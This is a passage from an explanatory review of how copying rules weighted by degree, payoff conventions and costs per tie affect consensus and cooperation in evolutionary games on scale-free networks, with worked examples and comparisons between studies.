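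The hub's advantage shrinks well before that point. Brewster and colleagues give an exact formula for networks in which players have only two degrees, which covers both examples above. When a quarter of the steps are pushing, the shared player's fixation probability falls from 0.33 to 0.26, and the star hub's falls from 0.50 to 0.19. So even without payoffs, the claim that hubs spread their strategies more depends heavily on the assumption that the player who changes strategy is the one who chose whom to copy.

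*A generalized voter model on complex networks* (Schneider-Mizell and Sander, 2008) sets the direction of copying separately from the choice of who meets. The model first selects two neighbours, i and j, and then i copies j's strategy with probability k_j^α/(k_i^α + k_j^α). A player's long-run weight is proportional to k^α, regardless of how the model selects the pairs. If it selects a random player and a random neighbour, α = 1 reproduces the voter model and α = −1 the invasion process. Selecting random ties with α = 0 gives the rule in which degree makes no difference.

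Their α therefore has a different meaning from the influence exponent. Under degree-weighted choice, hubs have an advantage even at α = 0 because many neighbours consult them, whereas in Schneider-Mizell and Sander's model they have none at α = 0. Unlike degree-weighted choice, their model can also make a hub slow to change strategy. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours with two ties each. If the model selects a random player and then a random neighbour of that player, the hub takes part in about 11 meetings a round. At α = 2, it adopts the neighbour's strategy in one of every 101 meetings where the two differ, so even if all its neighbours used the other strategy, it would change only about once in nine rounds. Under degree-weighted choice without payoffs, the same hub would copy one of its neighbours every round, whatever α is.

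### How long agreement takes

The fixation probabilities describe where the process ends, but it may take many rounds to get there. In the voter model, N players who all have ties to one another and start out evenly divided need about 0.69·N rounds to agree. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (Redner, 2017) explains that the same formula holds on other networks where neighbors' degrees are unrelated, with N replaced by an "effective" population of N⟨k⟩²/⟨k²⟩. Hubs raise ⟨k²⟩ and so lower this number, since a few of them determine what many low-degree players do. For 5,000 players, agreement takes about 3,500 rounds if everyone has ties to everyone else, and about 1,600 in a network with the degrees of Ren and colleagues' BA network.

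A moderate preference for hubs speeds up agreement further. Fotouhi and Rabbat simulated a network of 1,500 players grown by preferential attachment, in which each newcomer brought 20 ties, and found that agreement came sooner at α = 0.5 than at 0.2, and sooner still at 0.8. In the corresponding formula, the effective population becomes N⟨k^(1+α)⟩²/⟨k^(2+2α)⟩. For the network of 5,000 at α = 1, this gives a time of only about 50 rounds, which is surely too short, because the formula relies on the same estimate that gives the largest hubs more consultations than they have neighbours.

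Baronchelli and colleagues tested the formula on fixed networks and found that it works for small exponents but can greatly underestimate the time for large ones. A refined calculation that also tracks whether neighbours hold different strategies matched their simulations at an exponent of 1.5. It failed at higher values because each player then consults only its best-connected neighbour, so different regions of the network become practically independent and may settle on different strategies.

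Suppose two hubs with 20 ties each are neighbours, and all their other neighbours have two ties. At α = 1, each hub consults one of its low-degree neighbours about two-thirds of the time. At α = 5, it does so about once in 5,300 rounds and otherwise consults the other hub. The low-degree neighbour it consults has most likely copied its strategy from one of the two hubs anyway. Another such pair elsewhere in the network could keep the opposite strategy for a very long time. For any finite α, the long-run weights still give the correct odds that each strategy eventually wins, but a simulation of 20,000 rounds may stop long before one has won.

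Influence that depends strongly on degree can also delay agreement in other models, for different reasons. In Schneider-Mizell and Sander's model, the delay comes from players with more ties than any of their neighbours. At high α these players hardly ever copy a neighbour, and a few of them can delay agreement across a large network. On a network of two groups, where every player is tied to everyone in the other group and no one in its own, agreement was fastest in the ordinary voter model (α = 1), and either raising or lowering α slowed it. Degree-weighted choice cannot have this effect there, because all of a player's neighbours have the same degree.

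In *Effects of social diversity on the emergence of global consensus*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2009) modelled neighbours who meet over a random tie and both adopt the opinion of one of them. The probability of choosing each neighbour's opinion is proportional to that neighbour's degree raised to the power α. On networks with hubs, agreement was fastest at an intermediate α, so some extra influence for well-connected players sped up agreement, but too much slowed it.

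In *Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks* (Moretti, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2012), a player's degree determines how often they reconsider their opinion, but they still copy a random neighbour when they do. If the tendency to reconsider varies strongly with degree, the time to agreement grows faster than the population size. This is true whether hubs or low-degree players rarely reconsider, because either way one group seldom changes its mind. Since players choose whom to copy at random, the result is not evidence that a preference for copying hubs slows agreement.

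Agreement can take longer when players prefer to copy neighbours with a similar number of ties. Moretti, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Heterogenous mean-field analysis of a generalized voter-like model on networks*, made players less likely to copy a neighbour the more their degrees differed. The time to reach agreement was roughly inversely proportional to the difference in degree that players tolerated. When that tolerance is small, low-degree players seldom copy hubs, so strategies no longer spread quickly through hubs.

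## How payoffs decide whether a hub's strategy is adopted

A hub's strategy spreads only if the neighbours who consult it also copy it. When deciding whether to copy, a player compares its own payoff with the hub's, so adoption depends on how much the hub earns. The hub's payoff depends on whether players compare accumulated or averaged payoffs.

Consider a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, 10 of whom cooperate, in the one-parameter prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5. One of its defecting neighbours has two ties, one to the hub and one to another cooperator. With the Fermi function and K = 0.1, the two conventions give opposite results:

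| Payoff | Cooperating hub | Defecting neighbour | Chance that the neighbour copies the hub | Chance that the hub copies the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 10 | 3 | practically 1 | practically 0 |
| Averaged | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

With accumulated payoffs, a hub's many ties make its neighbours more likely to copy it and make it less likely to copy them. In this game, a cooperator earns more than a defector if it has more than b times as many cooperating neighbours. Only a defector with at least seven cooperating neighbours could therefore earn more than this hub, and only about 11% of players in a BA network with an average of four ties have seven or more.

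Averaging removes the advantage. A cooperator's averaged payoff is the share of its neighbours who cooperate, and a defector's is b times that share, so the number of ties drops out. The hub even helps its defecting neighbours overtake it, because each of them earns 1.5 from their tie to it. A defector with no other ties averages 1.5, and one with two ties averages at least 0.75, while the hub can't average more than 1 even if all its neighbours cooperate. The hub still averages more than some defectors. For example, a defector with four ties whose only cooperating neighbour is the hub averages 0.375 and copies the hub 78% of the time.

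### Why being copied helps a cooperating hub

Accumulated payoffs give an advantage to any hub, whatever its strategy, so they don't by themselves explain why cooperation should spread. The explanation is that, as mentioned earlier, being copied raises a cooperating hub's payoff and lowers a defecting hub's. Suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub each have 20 neighbours, 10 of them cooperators, and b is again 1.5:

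| Neighbours who have switched to the hub's strategy | Cooperating hub's payoff | Defecting hub's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 11 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |

The defecting hub starts with the higher payoff, but it loses this lead once two neighbours of each hub have switched. After that, the cooperating hub becomes harder and harder to displace, while the defecting hub's payoff keeps falling as more neighbours copy it.

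Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, followed this process in a simulation with b = 1.5. Each hub first gathered neighbours that shared its strategy. Hubs competed with each other later, because a hub choosing uniformly among its neighbours seldom picks another hub as its role model. By then the cooperating hubs earned more. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds. Its followers switched soon afterwards, and the cooperation level rose quickly and stayed high.

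A hub that has just switched to cooperating is vulnerable at first. If the neighbour it copied is its only cooperating neighbour, it earns 1, while each defecting follower earns 1.5 from it. With two cooperating neighbours it earns 2, more than those followers. Ties among hubs probably help, since they make a converted hub more likely to have several cooperating hubs as neighbours. That would fit the earlier finding by Santos and colleagues that cooperation does less well when the same players' ties are arranged randomly.

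The feedback also needs time to work. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, describe a defector in the best-connected position, surrounded only by cooperators. If all players copy their highest-earning neighbour at the same moment, those cooperators all defect at once, and defection may have spread through the network before the hub's payoff collapses. If players take turns, only some of the neighbours have copied the defector by the time its payoff starts to fall, and defection stays local. In their simulations, taking turns gave more cooperation under this rule and much less variation between runs.

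### Cooperation on networks with hubs

Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that BA networks raise cooperation far above the level on regular networks. Their 10,000 players accumulated payoffs, chose role models uniformly and copied by proportional imitation. Cooperators dominated at every b between 1 and 2, and at every r in the snowdrift game. Tomassini and colleagues reproduced the result with the same number of players, an average degree of 4 and 50 runs for each setting. Cooperation fell early in these runs and then recovered, sometimes very late, as one would expect if defecting hubs start ahead.

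In this version of proportional imitation, a player x copies a better-paid neighbour y with probability

(P_y − P_x) / (D·k_max)

where P is the accumulated payoff, D is the gap between the highest and lowest payoff in a single game, and k_max is the larger of the two degrees. In the example above, the defecting neighbour would copy the hub with probability 7/(1.5 × 20), or 0.23, and the hub would never copy the neighbour. So the hub wins as before, only more slowly.

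Dividing the payoff difference by the larger degree protects hubs in a way unrelated to their earnings. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, compare two cooperators surrounded by equally strong defectors, each of whom has three cooperating neighbours. If S is 0, a cooperator with three such neighbours always switches when it gets the chance, but one with six switches only half the time. It would be more natural for the second to be under more pressure to switch, or at least as much. They suggest dividing instead by the largest payoff difference possible between a player and the neighbour it might imitate, given their degrees, which makes both cooperators certain to switch.

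The 2006 study by Santos and colleagues covered a much wider set of games. They set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, a range that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, but cooperating alone gives the lowest. When everyone was connected to everyone else, cooperators died out in the prisoner's dilemma, as theory predicts for well-mixed populations. They survived for some prisoner's dilemma payoffs on a network where degrees varied only a little, and for a wider range of them on networks with hubs.

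Unequal degrees can change the outcome because they affect how much each player earns. Suppose a cooperator has N₁ neighbours, a defector has N₂, and each has N_D defecting neighbours. The cooperator earns N₁ + (S − 1)N_D and the defector earns (N₂ − N_D)T. When N₁ and N₂ are equal, the defector always earns more in a prisoner's dilemma. When N₁ is larger, the cooperator may earn more because it plays more games.

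All of these simulations started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) tested whether cooperation could arise among defectors. Cooperators appeared only when players changed strategy at random, which each of the 5,000 players did about once every 200 rounds. With accumulated payoffs, cooperation still spread widely when b was moderate, but at an average degree of 8, cooperators failed to take over the hubs when b exceeded about 1.8.

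They found much less cooperation in the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, and so loses c when it meets a defector. They varied b from 1 to 2 and set c = b − 1, and cooperation collapsed at all but the lowest values. The example shows why. At b = 1.5 the hub now earns 10 from its cooperating neighbours and loses 5 to the others. If fewer than a third of its neighbours cooperate, its total is negative, and having many ties makes it worse.

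Cooperation that relies on hubs can also fail to recover when a few of them defect. Tomassini and colleagues let their simulations settle and then switched one to five cooperating hubs to defection. With accumulated payoffs, about one-sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs at b = 1.8 and one-third of the snowdrift runs at r = 0.5 had not recovered 6,000 rounds later. Changing a few players at random had no lasting effect.

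### What averaging does to the result

Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, responded directly to Santos and Pacheco. They too put 10,000 players on BA networks, with an average degree of 4, but they averaged the payoffs. They tried three adoption rules:

- When players copied the neighbour with the highest averaged payoff, cooperators survived at every b, but in small numbers over much of the range.
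- Under proportional imitation, almost none remained once b exceeded 1.4.
- Under the Fermi function, with K between 0.02 and 0.04, they died out completely above a threshold in b, which was lower when there was more noise.

In Wu and colleagues' model, the extra cooperation came from hubs adding up their earnings, and the hubs contributed little without it. Two comparisons support this. When Wu and colleagues went back to accumulated payoffs in the second of these rules, cooperation again dominated at every b. When they moved the players to a random network in which everyone had exactly four neighbours, the averaged-payoff results were broadly the same as on the BA network.

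Szolnoki and colleagues interpolated between the two conventions by setting each player's payoff to w times the accumulated payoff plus (1 − w) times the averaged one. (They wrote this weight as α, but it is unrelated to the influence exponent.) At w = 1, cooperation dominated for every b up to 2. It declined steadily as w fell, and at w = 0 cooperators practically disappeared for b above 1.2, much as on regular networks. Tomassini and colleagues found the same steady decline when they divided accumulated payoffs by k^d and raised d from 0 to 1.

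The overall decline does not reveal that the direction of copying changed abruptly at w = 0. For every w above 0, strategies spread mainly from players with many ties to players with few. At w = 0 this reversed, and only players with few ties passed on their strategies. At b = 1.5, most hubs kept cooperating until w was nearly 0, while many low-degree players began to defect at much higher values of w.

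In the example, the hub and its neighbour have equal payoffs when 10w + 0.5(1 − w) = 3w + 1.5(1 − w), which gives w = 1/8. The hub is therefore ahead of this neighbour if accumulated payoffs make up more than an eighth of the mixture. A hub with 100 ties would need a much smaller weight.

Cooperation declines even though cooperators keep winning the hubs, because they lose them again before they have converted the neighbourhood. Szolnoki and colleagues observed that hubs change strategy far more often when w is close to 0. The feedback in the earlier table also exists under averaging, since a cooperating hub's averaged payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 as neighbours copy the hub, while a defecting hub's falls from 0.75 to 0. But the hub's lead is too small to keep it from changing strategy while its neighbours are switching.

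Averaging payoffs matters less on dense networks, at least when cooperators are rare at first. When Ichinose and Sayama raised the average degree from 4 to 16, cooperation fell if payoffs were accumulated but rose if they were averaged, which narrowed the gap between the two. In their account, sparse networks favour cooperation under accumulated payoffs because a lone cooperator with few ties meets fewer defectors. Under averaged payoffs, more ties make it likelier that a rare cluster of cooperators will be connected to another. The average degree made less difference when half the players cooperated at the start.

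### What ties cost

Averaging payoffs can take away the hubs' advantage, and so can subtracting a small fixed amount for each tie. In a well-mixed population, or on a network where everybody has the same degree, adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing because the differences between players stay the same. But when payoffs are accumulated on a network with unequal degrees, raising every payoff in the game by a gives a player with k ties an extra a·k, so the difference between two players changes by a times the difference between their degrees. Luthi and colleagues proved this for proportional imitation.

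If each player in the example loses 0.5 a round for each tie, the hub's accumulated payoff drops from 10 to 0 and the neighbour's from 3 to 2, so the hub now copies the defector. The temptation to defect does not change, because a defector still earns 0.5 more than a cooperator against a cooperator, and both earn the same against a defector. The hub's payoff falls below the neighbour's once the loss per tie exceeds 7/18, or about 0.39.

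Raising every payoff can also weaken cooperation. When mutual defection pays nothing, a defecting hub's payoff falls to 0 once all its neighbours have copied it. If every payoff rises by 5, a hub with 20 such neighbours still earns 100, while a neighbour with two ties can earn at most 11.5. Tomassini and colleagues tried this shift and found high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others. A shift of −1 lowered cooperation. In the snowdrift game, Luthi and colleagues found that BA networks had less cooperation than a square grid after a shift of −1, and no more than random networks after a shift of +1.

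This seriously limits the results from 2005 and 2006. With accumulated payoffs on a BA network, setting P to 0 is a substantive assumption that a tie between two defectors is neither a burden nor a benefit, although modellers usually make this choice and call it a harmless rescaling.

Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, worked out the consequences of a cost h for every tie. He compared BA networks of 5,000 players, average degree 8, with random networks where everyone had eight neighbours. On the latter the cost made no difference. On the BA networks he found three regimes:

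| Cost per tie | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Hubs earn the most and rarely change strategy, and cooperation spreads from them |
| 0.24 to about 2 | Earnings fall with degree, hubs change strategy more often than others, and the advantage of the BA network shrinks and disappears |
| Above about 2 | Low-degree players lose least, hold on to their initial strategies for a very long time and pass them to the hubs |

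The BA network still had more cooperation than the regular one for T up to 1.4 at h = 0.3, but only up to 1.1 at h = 0.6, and for no value of T at h = 1. In the third regime, about half of the players were cooperating after 5,000 rounds whatever T was, but only because the process had hardly moved from its starting point. In some runs, low-degree players kept their original strategies for more than 300,000 rounds, and Masuda expected cooperation to fall eventually.

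The threshold of 0.24 seems low when a tie between two cooperators yields 1. The fall in cooperation at the start of a run probably helps explain this. Many ties then connect two defectors and yield nothing, so even a modest charge can turn a hub's many ties into a net loss before cooperation recovers.

Sułkowski had independently found, in a 2005 bachelor's thesis at the University of Warsaw, that such a cost reduces cooperation. Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki extended that work in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023). In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025), Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi examined the point at which cooperation breaks down. They simulated 10,000 players with an average degree of 4 and very little noise (K = 0.01), and let a player adopt the other strategy by mistake about once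 in a thousand updates.

At T = 1.1 nearly everyone cooperated until the cost reached about 0.58, and just beyond that cooperation dropped abruptly to a much lower level. A calculation that tracks only the strategies of players and of neighbouring pairs gave a threshold of 0.59. Masuda's figures agree well with this, since his BA networks at h = 0.6 kept their advantage only up to T = 1.1. The critical cost was lower when T was higher.

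Close to the critical cost, the population switched back and forth between almost full cooperation and a mixture of the two strategies. Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi attribute the switching to hubs. When a cooperating hub defects by mistake, its high payoff helps defection spread, and cooperation returns when the hub changes back. Larger populations switched over a narrower range of costs, but they did not stay longer in each state. One might expect longer stays if a switch required many players to change independently, so one hub's mistake can evidently tip a large population as easily as a small one.

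### How unequal the network is

If hubs help cooperation, a network with more extreme hubs might help it more. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, tested this with accumulated payoffs and uniform choice. They grew networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4, using a parameter to set how strongly newcomers preferred older members. They varied the harshness of the dilemma with a single number λ, setting T = λ and S = 1 − λ, so that the temptation and the exploited cooperator's loss rose together.

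With fairly noisy copying (K about 3.3), cooperators were certain to win over the widest range of λ when the preference parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9. Greater inequality made defectors less certain to win in harsh dilemmas and cooperators less certain to win in mild ones, which widened the range of dilemmas in between where either strategy could take over. Pinheiro and Hartmann grouped players by degree and found that in this range the initial strategies of the best-connected group predicted the final outcome well, while those of the other players predicted it poorly. Cooperation still rarely survived without enough cooperators outside the hubs.

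"Intermediate" is relative to the range they studied. Their formula for very large networks gives a degree exponent of 1 + 1/α, where α is their preference parameter, not the influence exponent. Setting α to 0.5 gives the BA network's exponent of 3, while the best range of α corresponds to exponents between about 2.1 and 2.7. Degrees in the BA network are thus slightly more equal than at the optimum, and the exponent of 2.3 that Barabási and Albert fitted to film actors falls within the best range. But these numbers depend on the population of 1,000 and the amount of noise, so they are a poor guide to any real network.

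### What the payoff conventions stand for

Using accumulated payoffs makes sense when people can see, and care about, how much somebody has gained in total. A trader with 50 customers may earn more than one with five even if each deal is less profitable, and neighbours can see that wealth in the size of the trader's house. Luthi and colleagues also point out that people with many ties have managed to form and keep them, perhaps because they have better social skills.

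Averaged payoffs suit cases where people judge a strategy by how well it works in a typical encounter. A shopkeeper deciding whether to give credit might ask other shopkeepers how often their customers repaid them, and the number of customers would not matter. Averaging is also reasonable when time is limited. Someone with 50 friends probably sees each of them less than someone with five does, so their total number of encounters may be similar.

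A cost per tie represents the effort of building and maintaining a relationship, such as visits, messages or favours. Masuda suggests that costly participation may be relevant to environmental problems and political conflicts, where people often have to take part and the best available result is the least bad one. Luthi and colleagues say that averaging payoffs roughly captures the cost of ties. However, averaging makes degree irrelevant to earnings, whereas with a high enough cost per tie, additional ties lower earnings.

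Luthi and colleagues propose a third convention, in which a player adds up how much each game paid above the minimum it could have guaranteed itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is P, because a defector never gets less. Adding a constant to all payoffs then has no effect, and cooperation on BA networks fell between the levels for accumulated and averaged payoffs. The convention would fit people who compare what they earned with what they could have been sure of getting in the same relationships. A modeller can't use it to determine whether ties are costly, however, because any charge for a tie lowers the payoff and the minimum equally.

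Costs may also be fixed for each person instead of each tie, roughly as when a volunteer shares one free evening a week among however many friends need help. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which benefits may be proportional to the costs players spend. Cooperation did especially well when each cooperator divided one fixed cost among all its neighbours. Suppose a cooperating hub has 20 neighbours, 10 of them cooperators with two ties each, and each unit of cost produces 1.5 units of benefit. Each of the 10 spends half a unit on the hub, worth 0.75, so the hub receives 7.5 at a cost of 1. If each cooperator instead spent one unit on each tie, the hub would receive 15 at a cost of 20.

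Ren and colleagues averaged payoffs in the simulations that introduced degree-weighted choice, so raising α made neighbours consult hubs more often, but the hubs' total earnings still did not count. Accumulated payoffs would suit their argument from status better if status comes partly from visible overall success.

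## Cooperation under degree-weighted and uniform choice

Three simulation studies measured how the cooperation level changes with the influence exponent α. In all three, players on a BA network cooperated more with a moderate preference for copying hubs (moderate positive α) than under uniform choice. The results differ for negative α, where players prefer role models with few ties. This preference also raised cooperation in the simulations by Ren and colleagues, but in those by Du and colleagues it lowered cooperation and left no cooperators over most of the range of b.

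The networks and payoffs also differed. The largest hub's degree in the table is an estimate from the BA degree distribution, which gives that hub about m√N ties in a network of N players where each new player adds m ties.

| | Ren and colleagues | Du and colleagues | *Diversity-optimized cooperation on complex networks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift | Public goods |
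| Players | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average degree | 4 | About 8 | 4 |
| Largest hub | About 140 ties | About 125 ties | About 90 ties |
| Payoffs | Averaged | Accumulated, with averaged payoffs for comparison | Both |
| Positive α | Cooperation rises; in the prisoner's dilemma it peaks and then falls | Cooperation peaks | Cooperation peaks near α = 1 |
| Negative α | Cooperation rises and levels off | Cooperation falls | Cooperation is lower than at the peak |

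### What happened as α changed

In Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose steadily as α fell below 0 and then levelled off. As α rose above 0, cooperation climbed sharply to a peak and then declined. The peak came at a higher α when the temptation b was larger. Positive α gave more cooperation than negative α at small b, but less at large b.

Their explanation is that hubs spread whichever strategy is profitable. If defectors earn only slightly more than cooperators, influential players help cooperation. If defection is very profitable, these players lead their neighbours to defect, and limiting their influence is better for cooperation.

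The last section's example of a cooperating and a defecting hub supports this. At b = 1.5, the cooperating hub's payoff equals the defecting hub's once two neighbours of each hub have switched. At b = 1.1 it is higher after one neighbour of each has switched, and at b = 1.8 only after three. The longer the defecting hub earns more, the more defectors a preference for hubs creates. This suggests that the best positive α should fall as b rises, but it rose, and Ren and colleagues do not explain why.

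In the snowdrift game, cooperation rose and then levelled off as α moved away from 0 in either direction, for nearly every value of r. Some cooperators survived even when r was close to 1. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a cooperator still earns 1 − r from a defector, while two defectors earn nothing from each other.

Ren and colleagues published these levels only as curves and did not state how much noise they used. The direction of the effects is clear, but their size is hard to determine.

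Du and colleagues played the same two games on a smaller and denser network and let players compare accumulated payoffs. Cooperation again peaked at a positive α. At negative α it shrank, and in the prisoner's dilemma no cooperators remained once b exceeded 1.2. With averaged payoffs, cooperators died out in the prisoner's dilemma at α = 0, and at b = 1.0 the cooperation level jumped from 0 to 1 just above α = 0.

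In the public goods game of *Diversity-optimized cooperation on complex networks*, cooperation peaked near α = 1. The peak's position depended only weakly on the enhancement factor r, and the peak remained when payoffs were normalised. The paper concludes that players should learn more often from neighbours with higher degrees, "but only to a certain extent". *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), a review of group games, also reports that choosing neighbours with a probability linear in their degree works best. The review probably relies on these simulations, so it adds little independent support.

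A best α near 1 matches the exponent of preferential attachment, but this is probably a coincidence, because the power law plays no part in how players choose role models. The best α also changed with b in Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a moderate preference for hubs helps

When players compare accumulated payoffs, a preference for hubs can speed up the competition between hubs, which Szolnoki and colleagues found to be slow under uniform choice. Suppose a defecting hub has 20 neighbours, of which one is a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours of its own and the other 19 have two neighbours each. The defecting hub picks the cooperating hub as its role model 5% of the time under uniform choice, 34% of the time at α = 1, and 84% of the time at α = 2. If the cooperating hub earns more, the defecting hub should therefore switch to cooperation much sooner under degree-weighted choice.

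Averaged payoffs require a different explanation. Ren and colleagues argue that leaders keep their strategies because they have very high incomes, but players in their simulations compare income per tie, so a hub's many ties give it no such advantage. Szolnoki and colleagues found that without this advantage, cooperators can take over hubs but often lose them before the neighbours start cooperating too.

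Degree-weighted choice may help cooperation by making a hub's neighbours copy it faster. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, each of whom has three other neighbours with four ties each. Under uniform choice, an average of five of the hub's neighbours consult it each round. At α = 1, an average of 12.5 do. The hub still consults only one neighbour a round, so a hub that has just switched to cooperation can gain more followers before it might switch back. A defecting hub also gains followers faster, but its payoff falls as they copy it.

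This may also explain why the benefit shrinks at large b. Faster copying helps cooperators only after enough of a cooperating hub's neighbours have switched to cooperation to put the hub ahead in payoff, and more must switch when defection has a higher payoff.

### Negative exponents and the payoff convention

Ren and colleagues' simulations differ most obviously from those of Du and colleagues in how players compare payoffs. This difference explains much of the disagreement over negative α, though probably not all of it.

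With accumulated payoffs, hubs' high earnings help cooperation only if other players consult the hubs. In the last example, the hub receives five consultations a round under uniform choice but only 1.25 at α = −1. Cooperation on BA networks is already high at α = 0 under this convention, so it can fall a long way when players prefer low-degree role models.

With averaged payoffs, Ren and colleagues' players probably cooperated little at α = 0, at least when b was large, judging by Wu, Xu and Wang's simulations, described earlier. If so, changing α could hardly have reduced cooperation, but this does not explain why negative α increased it.

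Removing the hubs' extra influence probably did not raise cooperation much by itself. At α = −1, all players have roughly the same long-run weight if their neighbours' degrees are unrelated to their own, much as they would on a network where everybody has the same degree. When payoffs were averaged, Wu and colleagues found broadly the same cooperation on such a network as on the BA network.

Strongly negative α may also isolate small groups of players. Suppose a player has two neighbours, one with three ties and one with ten. At α = −5, which Ren and colleagues used in one of their snowdrift runs, the player picks the neighbour with three ties 99.8% of the time. If that neighbour's other two neighbours have 8 and 15 ties, it picks the first player 99.9% of the time. The two players therefore almost always pick each other. If both cooperate at the start, neither has a defector to copy except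 in the rare rounds when one of them picks another neighbour.

The payoff convention affects what happens in those rounds. Suppose that the neighbour with ten ties is a defector with two cooperating neighbours, that b = 1.5 and K = 0.1, and that the first player has its cooperating partner as its only cooperating neighbour:

| Payoff | First player (cooperates) | Neighbour with ten ties (defects) | Chance that the first player copies it | Average time until it does so |
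|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 1 | 3 | Practically 1 | About 400 rounds |
| Averaged | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | About 3,500 rounds |

The cooperating player lasts more than eight times as long with averaged payoffs. This would help explain why negative α preserved cooperators in Ren and colleagues' simulations but not in those of Du and colleagues. Network density probably matters too. A player in Du and colleagues' network has at least four ties. If its neighbours have 5, 6, 8 and 12 ties, it picks the least connected one only 66% of the time at α = −5, so it is much less isolated.

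If this is right, part of the gain at negative α reflects the starting conditions rather than the game. At α = −10, the first player would look at its other neighbour only about once in 170,000 rounds, and Ren and colleagues' simulations lasted 20,000. Since half of the players start as cooperators, about a quarter of these isolated pairs begin with two cooperators and would keep cooperating whatever b was. That fits their findings that cooperation levels off at very negative α and that, at large b, it is higher for negative than for positive α. Masuda's simulations with high costs per tie had a similar problem. Starting with only a few cooperators would test the idea, because cooperation at negative α should then be much lower if isolated pairs keep their initial strategies.

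Du and colleagues' comparison with averaged payoffs comes closest to directly testing the payoff convention, but it does not reproduce the earlier result. At b = 1.0, they found a jump from no cooperation to full cooperation at a positive α. Ren and colleagues show a run for the same b, with α = −1 and averaged payoffs, in which cooperators and defectors coexisted and the share of cooperators fluctuated around a stable average.

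The value b = 1.0 also makes this a poor test of how α affects a social dilemma. A player then earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour whether it cooperates or defects, so there is no temptation to defect. Defection can still spread through imitation. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are neighbours with four ties each, and each has one cooperator among its other three neighbours. The defector has two cooperating neighbours, including this cooperator, and averages 0.5. The cooperator has only one and averages 0.25. With K = 0.1, the cooperator copies the defector 92% of the time if it picks that neighbour, even though defecting would not raise its own payoff.

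The payoff convention therefore probably accounts for the losses that Du and colleagues found at negative α. It is less certain that it accounts for Ren and colleagues' gains, because the two studies also differed in network density, noise and number of players. Separating these effects would require running both conventions on the same network, with the same noise and several starting shares of cooperators.

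### How far the curves can be trusted

All three studies used BA networks, which is a serious limitation for a rule that depends on differences in degree. If players with similar degrees tend to be neighbours, the rule differs little from uniform choice at any moderate α. If low-degree players are mostly tied to hubs, α has more effect on their choice of role model, unless all their neighbours are hubs of equal degree.

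According to the 2013 review, players in the public goods game started to cooperate at a lower enhancement factor when players with dissimilar degrees were more likely to be neighbours. Clustering, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, also helped cooperation. BA networks have little clustering, while groups of friends and colleagues usually have a lot. The best α on a BA network may therefore not be the best for a real community, even one with the same degree distribution.

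The networks were also small. By the estimate in the table, the largest hub in Du and colleagues' network has ties to about an eighth of the population, compared with less than 3% in Ren and colleagues' network, so a single hub can affect the outcome much more in the smaller network. Du and colleagues found that at positive α the share of cooperators depends greatly on the hubs' initial strategies, so individual runs probably vary a lot at the cooperation peak.

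Averaging a small number of runs is risky under these conditions. If half of all runs end with nearly everybody cooperating and the other half with nearly everybody defecting, the average over 20 runs, the number Ren and colleagues used, has a standard error of 0.11, so two points on a curve could easily differ by 0.2 by chance. With 1,000 runs the standard error would be 0.016. In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph*, Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with different networks and starting strategies. They also plotted the distribution of cooperation levels near the point where cooperation breaks down. Such a plot can show when an average of 0.5 comes from populations that are almost never half cooperative.

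The founding studies report little about how much results varied between runs. The general pattern at positive α is still fairly reliable, because it appeared in three games and under both payoff conventions. The exact position of a peak is less reliable, especially when it is read off a graph.

### Vaccination and other later uses

Researchers have since used the rule in models of vaccination, which poses a problem similar to the public goods game. A vaccinated person also protects others, and people who skip the vaccine can benefit from this protection without contributing to it.

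In *Suppressing Epidemic Spreading by Imitating Hub Nodes' Strategy* (2020), each player picks a neighbour to imitate with probability proportional to that neighbour's degree, which is degree-weighted choice at α = 1. This preference for hubs greatly increased vaccination and made the epidemic much smaller. The paper's explanation is that hubs are very willing to vaccinate when vaccination is voluntary, so players who prefer to imitate them also vaccinate more often. A mean-field calculation, which replaces each player's neighbours with averages, agreed with the simulations.

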